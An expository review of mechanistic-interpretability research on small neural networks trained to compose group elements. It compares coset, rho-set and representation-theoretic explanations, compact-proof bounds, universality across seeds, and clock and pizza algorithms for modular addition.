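H₅ fixes only one line in the standard irrep, and the smallest ρ-set of every other irrep of S5 also meets this condition. Wu and colleagues state the equivalence without the condition, but the equivalence can fail without it. The two-element subgroup generated by a single swap fixes a three-dimensional subspace of the standard irrep, so a table can pass both tests and still be a sum of several projected ρ-sets. Wu and colleagues' account of the networks doesn't depend on the unconditional claim, because they checked the form of the tables directly and found that A was close to a product of two vectors. Marchetti and colleagues use matrices of this form in their construction and describe the two findings as essentially equivalent.

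Neither lying in one irrep nor being constant on cosets is enough by itself. The standard character lies in one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on cosets. A table that is 1 on H₅ and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but mixes the standard irrep with the trivial one. Even together, the two properties don't imply that the neurons cover every pair or that they share the vector a, and the cancellation depends on both of these facts. In their first draft, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu and colleagues listed unifying the earlier findings as a contribution. In the published version, they changed this to "a step towards unifying" them.

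### Testing an explanation with a compact proof

The trained networks are all nearly perfect, so their accuracy cannot show which explanation is right. Wu and colleagues instead measured how much each explanation helps to prove that a network is accurate. They used compact proofs, a method that co-author Jason Gross had introduced with others in 2024. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

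The program that computes the bound takes the network's weights and a description of what each neuron supposedly does. It builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in that network. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this limit for an input, the real network must also get that input right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test. A false description can make the bound too low but never too high, because the program compares the description with the actual weights.

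A good explanation reduces computation. For a group of size |G| and a network with m neurons, the ρ-set program takes time proportional to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for brute force, partly because bi-equivariance lets it find the idealised network's lead from a single input pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. It averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fit the explanation on inspection. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the search for each network's description, which Wu and colleagues repeated several times, keeping the description that gave the best bound.

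The coset program could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Its idealised networks favoured the right answer, but the margin was smaller than the possible difference between the idealised and real networks. Coset membership alone doesn't determine a neuron's value on each coset or the size of its output weights, so the program had to use worst-case assumptions for both. Wu and colleagues wrote this program themselves and acknowledge that some of its assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also proved that a coset circuit would have perfect accuracy under additional conditions, but the trained networks didn't meet those conditions closely.

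The other 45 networks deviate from the ρ-set explanation in two ways. In some, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron. The relabelling then fails, because x and y remain inside the ReLU. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs (b, b′) are missing, so relabelling no longer leaves the sum unchanged. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, as one might estimate an integral from a sample of points. Deviations were about as common in S4 (48% of networks) and much more common in A5 (78%).

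A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, since a wrong description is unlikely to match the weights closely enough to yield one. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The 0% result therefore shows that the coset account is incomplete as a basis for this proof, but it doesn't rule out that the neurons test cosets. In all 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, the tables were constant on cosets and confined to single irreps.

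### The interventions on a group without subgroups

Stander and colleagues based much of their confidence on altering the networks, for example by swapping the embeddings. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so a network has no useful cosets to test.

The effects were in the same direction as in S5. Swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%. Reversing the sign of one input's values reduced it to zero, while reversing both left it at 99.69%. Using the absolute value cut the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Noise that raised the neurons' inputs by an average of 1 reduced accuracy to 49.8%, and noise that lowered them by the same average amount reduced it to 83.17%.

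The coset account passed these interventions, which could have refuted it, but a quite different algorithm passes them too. For instance, swapping the embeddings will break almost any network that has learned two different embedding tables. The interventions add little to the stronger evidence for the coset account, which is that neurons in S5 networks take nearly constant values on cosets.

### Two groups with the same character table

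Brook Stefanou tried another way to separate the two original accounts in a 2026 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. A character table lists the characters of all of a group's irreps, and two different groups can have the same table. Stefanou used two such groups, each with 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group also contains 52 elements that behave like rotations, but each of its other elements has to be applied four times to return to the identity, instead of twice like a reflection.

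Both groups have four irreps of dimension 1 and 25 of dimension 2. The dihedral group's 25 can all be written with real numbers, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic, so their matrices need complex numbers even though their characters are real. Any difference in how networks handle the two groups must therefore come from something that characters don't capture.

Stefanou trained a small transformer on each group from 138 random seeds. The clearest difference was in learning speed. The dihedral networks generalised in 129 runs, after an average of about 22,000 passes through the training data. The dicyclic networks generalised in 112 runs, after an average of about 40,000 passes, and 17 of those that failed never got beyond memorisation. Networks with one hidden layer, which are closer to those in the S5 studies, also learned the dihedral group faster, in about 5,700 passes compared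 with 15,800. Neither account predicts this difference, since both describe only the finished network. The difference may depend on network size, because it nearly disappeared in a few runs with a transformer four times as wide.

Stefanou tested the coset account by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the product's coset from the network's internal state. The probe often reached 100% accuracy. But the irreps the network was already using were enough to identify the coset equally well, so on average the probe found no additional coset information in either group. In networks with one hidden layer, the dihedral group showed an excess of 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero.

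Stefanou concluded that this rules out any advantage for cosets over irreps, but the probe covered only normal subgroups. In S5 that would mean testing A5 and leaving out H₁ to H₅, on which the coset account mainly depends. Testing only normal subgroups also removed much of the contrast between the two groups. The dihedral group has 53 two-element subgroups and the dicyclic group has one, but 52 of the 53 are generated by reflections and are not normal. Even a probe of every subgroup might find nothing extra in a network of ρ-set circuits, because tables constant on cosets can lie entirely within the irreps the network uses.

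McCracken, Wei and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*. They found that the neurons' inputs concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets, and that circuits based on these play a key role in how the networks multiply. This finding is about the neurons' structure, so it can hold even if a probe detects no coset information beyond the irreps.

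Stefanou also measured how much better the full matrices predicted the logits than the characters did. Across the 105 seeds on which both groups generalised, the full matrices explained an additional 0.063 of the variance for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group, a significant difference (p = 0.0019). Stefanou had expected the opposite order and couldn't explain the result. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, an earlier version with 38 seeds, found no significant difference (p = 0.25), and Stefanou had concluded then that there was no effect, not that there was too little data to detect one. The later difference depends partly on a few extreme runs and is no longer significant without the ten largest dihedral values.

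This was Stefanou's first interpretability project, and it covers one pair of groups. The measurements of the finished networks are correlational, so they show what information is present but not whether the network uses it. Stefanou could not remove the irrep information that cosets don't capture, because the directions used to separate cosets spanned all 64 dimensions of the transformer's internal state. The only reply to the post, apparently from a moderator, was a complaint that many such projects do no work to justify their importance. It didn't discuss the method or the results.

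## Do different networks learn the same solution?

Chughtai and colleagues worked out how one network multiplies so that they could compare it with others. They distinguished two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks share underlying principles but implement them through partly arbitrary features and circuits. For group composition, they counted each irrep as a feature and the weights that process it as a circuit. Finding different irreps in two networks is therefore evidence against strong universality, even if both networks use GCR.

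### Tests across groups, architectures and seeds

The experiments used seven groups: the cyclic groups C113 and C118, the dihedral groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6 and A5. Four networks with one hidden layer and four transformers were trained on each group, for a total of 56 networks.

The results mostly supported weak universality. In every group and both architectures, the irreps a network had learned accounted on average for at least 93% of the variance of its input and output tables. The product ρ(ab) made up only 8% to 17% of the hidden layer's variance, but removing it made the networks do worse than assigning every answer equal probability. Keeping only the ρ(ab) terms lowered the loss in the one-hidden-layer networks for all five non-commutative groups. In the cyclic groups it raised the loss, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.25 for the C118 transformers, so those networks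 must also use something that GCR leaves out.

Strong universality failed when Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks on S5 from different random seeds. Most networks learned two irreps, usually sign and standard, but some learned more. They learned the sign-standard irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The networks consistently learned sign first, but they didn't always learn the other irreps in order of dimension. Transformers learned fewer irreps than these simpler networks, although they have more parameters.

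Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the simplest irreps that could solve the task, using dimension as a rough measure of simplicity. Networks trained on S5 would then learn no irreps above four dimensions, but they commonly learned five-dimensional ones. They also learned the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard irrep, which has the same dimension and performs better for a given total size of weights.

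They concluded that reverse-engineering a behaviour in one network is not enough to understand it in networks generally. But they still hoped that researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of universal features for real tasks. Each network would contain some of the features in the table, just as each S5 network contains some of the group's irreps.

The evidence against strong universality doesn't depend much on GCR. Every lookup table in Wu and colleagues' S5 networks lies in a single irrep, so we can identify which irreps a network uses without knowing how it multiplies. But counting irreps may exaggerate the differences between networks. For example, Stander and colleagues' pentagon-based neurons can use either five-dimensional irrep, so they count as two features under GCR but one under the coset account.

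The evidence for a shared algorithm depends much more on GCR. Like a GCR network, a network of ρ-set circuits would have tables confined to a few irreps and a hidden layer containing a product of matrices. Even the ρ-set description, which is more detailed, fits only 55 of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks. The evidence that S5 networks share a complete algorithm is therefore weaker than the evidence that their single neurons are alike.

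### Why some irreps are more common

According to the ρ-set account, networks may learn the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard one because its circuit needs fewer neurons. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the irrep permutes. The standard irrep's ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. The sign-standard irrep multiplies the standard irrep's matrices for odd permutations by −1, so an odd permutation sends each of the five vectors to the negative of one of the five. Its ρ-set must therefore also include the five negatives, which brings the total to ten vectors and 100 neurons.

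Wu and colleagues worked out the smallest ρ-set for each irrep of S5:

| Irrep | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | Frequency in the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 (a special shortcut) | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 5 | 25 | Among the two most common |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 | Less common |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 | Less common |
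| The other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 | Less common |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | Never |

(They list the second five-dimensional irrep with 12 vectors in one place and 10 in another. The smaller number is correct, because S5 can permute ten vectors that correspond to the ten pairs of objects.)

The neuron counts fit the frequencies well at the extremes. A complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would need more than the hidden layer's 128 neurons. The counts fit less well in the middle, where one irrep needs 36 neurons and two need 100, but Chughtai and colleagues describe all three as about equally common. Wu and colleagues also compared their counts with frequencies that were already known, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones. Networks can also work with incomplete circuits. For A5, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of missing pairs by using 256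 neurons and less weight decay, but this had no significant effect.

### What theory predicts

Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, gave a theoretical reason why networks learn irreps. The margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over a wrong one. They showed that in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, the weights that give the largest margin for their size must have the features that Chughtai and colleagues observed. But in modular addition the largest margin requires every frequency, whereas the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56. Margin maximisation therefore explains why networks learn irreps better than it explains which ones they learn.

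He and colleagues studied the training process instead. They proved that each neuron settles on a single irrep (or an irrep and its conjugate). They also proved that the matrix A in a table of the form tr(Aρ(g)) becomes rank one, meaning a column vector times a row vector, and that the matrices for a neuron's three tables line up with one another. For an irrep with real matrices, these conditions imply the formulas with vectors a, b and b′ that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks.

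But the theorem doesn't involve cosets, and it doesn't require b and b′ to belong to a ρ-set or different neurons to share the same a. If b is an arbitrary vector, the table is generally not constant on the cosets of any subgroup. The theorem therefore explains the confinement to single irreps but not the coset structure, which presumably comes from something the theory leaves out, such as the ReLU, weight decay or the limited number of neurons.

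The theory assumes squared inputs, training on every pair (which rules out grokking), and a simplified training process with two stages. In the first, the weights can change direction but not length, and the outputs stay so small that all answers remain almost equally probable. Each neuron then develops independently of the others. In the second, the directions stay fixed and only the scale of the outputs grows. He and colleagues proved that the resulting network can reach perfect accuracy for a class of commutative groups. For non-commutative groups, they have only experimental evidence, mainly from a group of 21 elements.

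Their experiments suggest that the random starting weights determine which irrep a neuron learns. Irreps of higher dimension tend to start with a larger share of the weights, and training amplifies this advantage. In S4, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps. The S5 networks showed the opposite pattern and never learned the irrep of highest dimension. The quantity that training maximises has the same form for the standard and sign-standard irreps, so the theory can't explain why real networks learn one more often than the other.

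More is known about commutative groups, in which the order of composition doesn't matter. For these groups, He and colleagues proved that if no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate, a neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep. They also showed that if a neuron's tables are already aligned, it settles on the irrep with the largest starting coefficient. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that something like this "lottery ticket" might let researchers predict a network's features before training.

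These random choices average out in a very wide network. Every irrep is then equally represented, and the scores approach a fixed pattern. Apart from a constant, the right answer scores 2, and the results of combining each input with itself score 1 each. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, would get two points, while 1 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 4 + 4) would get one each. In this setting, the network as a whole behaves predictably even though its neurons' features are arbitrary. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from using small networks.

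Marchetti and colleagues proved that two-layer networks whose weights start close to zero learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each irrep is present in the encoding of the inputs. Changing the encoding can therefore change the order. With the one-hot encoding used in the S5 experiments, an irrep's strength depends only on its dimension. Standard and sign-standard have the same dimension, so this theory also gives no reason to expect networks to learn standard before sign-standard.

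### Computing the end point before training

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses only the multiplication table to predict where the embeddings will end up. Each embedding coordinate has one value for every element of S5, making a list of 120 numbers. These lists form a 120-dimensional space, in which an irrep of dimension d occupies d² dimensions.

Their prediction comes from the symmetry of the task. Multiplying the left input by g on its left and the right input by h on its right turns the answer ab into g(ab)h, which relabels the elements without changing the task. Jeong and colleagues proved that every such relabelling preserves a subspace only if the subspace is made up of complete irreps. A network also needs irreps that together distinguish all the elements. For S5, the smallest choice is either the standard or the sign-standard irrep, each of which occupies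 16 dimensions.

This argument concerns the task, and training could in principle lead to a different solution. In 20 ordinary training runs, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared size ended up in the predicted subspace, compared with about 13.3% initially. Confining the embeddings to that subspace from the start cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 steps to 150. Confining them to irreps that don't distinguish all the elements kept accuracy close to a ceiling Jeong and colleagues had calculated beforehand. With only the sign irrep, for example, accuracy over all pairs can't exceed 1 in 60.

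The prediction wasn't exact. Eight of the 20 networks finished with only 33% to 58% of their embeddings' squared size in the subspace and still generalised fully. The theorem permits larger sets of irreps, such as those some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned, but doesn't give the probability that a network will use one.

It also leaves open the choice between the two four-dimensional irreps. All 20 networks learned the standard one, even when the sign-standard irrep had the larger share at the start. But when Jeong and colleagues raised the sign-standard irrep's starting share slightly, to 15%, three of ten networks learned it instead, and at 18% all ten did. They don't know why networks learn the standard irrep by default, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is one possible reason. The time to generalise also varied with the seed, from 27,600 to 160,500 steps.

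*Math for AI safety*, published in September 2026, lists the general question as an open problem. The task is to find the probability that a network learns each possible set of irreps of a given group, as a function of the network's width and the strength of its weight decay. The network has one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights. A solution would have to reproduce the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues observed. It would predict how often each set appears across many networks, even if nobody could predict which set a particular seed would produce.

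### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Whether two networks have learned the same solution also depends on how detailed the description is. For example, researchers have found two ways to do modular addition with the same sines and cosines. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named them the Clock and the Pizza.

Both methods place each input on a circle, at angles α and β. A clock network adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. A pizza network takes the average of the two points:

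$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\big).$$

The average lies along a line whose angle is half the sum, which is what the network needs. But its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the answer. If the inputs are nearly opposite each other, the average is close to the centre and that frequency provides almost no information. Wu and colleagues note that a network using this method therefore needs several frequencies, even though each one could identify the answer in principle. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings influence which method a network learns, and that one network can contain both.

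*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 14 is the only number in both of these cosets.

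A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the algorithm uses approximate ones. Suppose a neuron follows a wave that completes 11 cycles over the range of numbers. With modulus 66, the wave repeats every six numbers, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6 get the same value. With modulus 67, numbers six apart get similar but not identical values. The neuron fires on a group of such numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and the output weights add up the evidence.

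McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's scores are sums of cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 4. They found logarithmic growth in trained networks with learned embeddings, including clocks and pizzas. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs instead learn all the possible frequencies, which number about half the modulus.

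The prediction about the number of frequencies is a real test of the theory. The finding that neurons fire on approximate cosets is less informative, because it follows largely from the assumption that neurons compute sine waves. A sine wave is positive over one stretch of each cycle, and the definition of an approximate coset allows stretches of almost any length. Clocks and pizzas both satisfy this definition, but so would many other networks built from sine waves.

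McCracken and colleagues also see the coset circuits in permutation networks as support for the same idea, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. On this view, networks trained on very different groups share one abstract algorithm. The networks still differ in how they combine their inputs and in which frequencies or irreps they learn. The evidence for universality is therefore stronger for more abstract descriptions, but those descriptions also leave out more about any particular network. A researcher who knows only that a network uses approximate cosets can't tell whether it is a clock or a pizza, or which frequencies to look for.

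### Fourier features in language models

Marchetti and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 that found related Fourier features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic, including *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* by Zhou and colleagues (2024). These models were trained on ordinary text rather than a multiplication table, so the features are not limited to toy networks. The features are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because the clock and pizza algorithms use the same sines and cosines in different ways.
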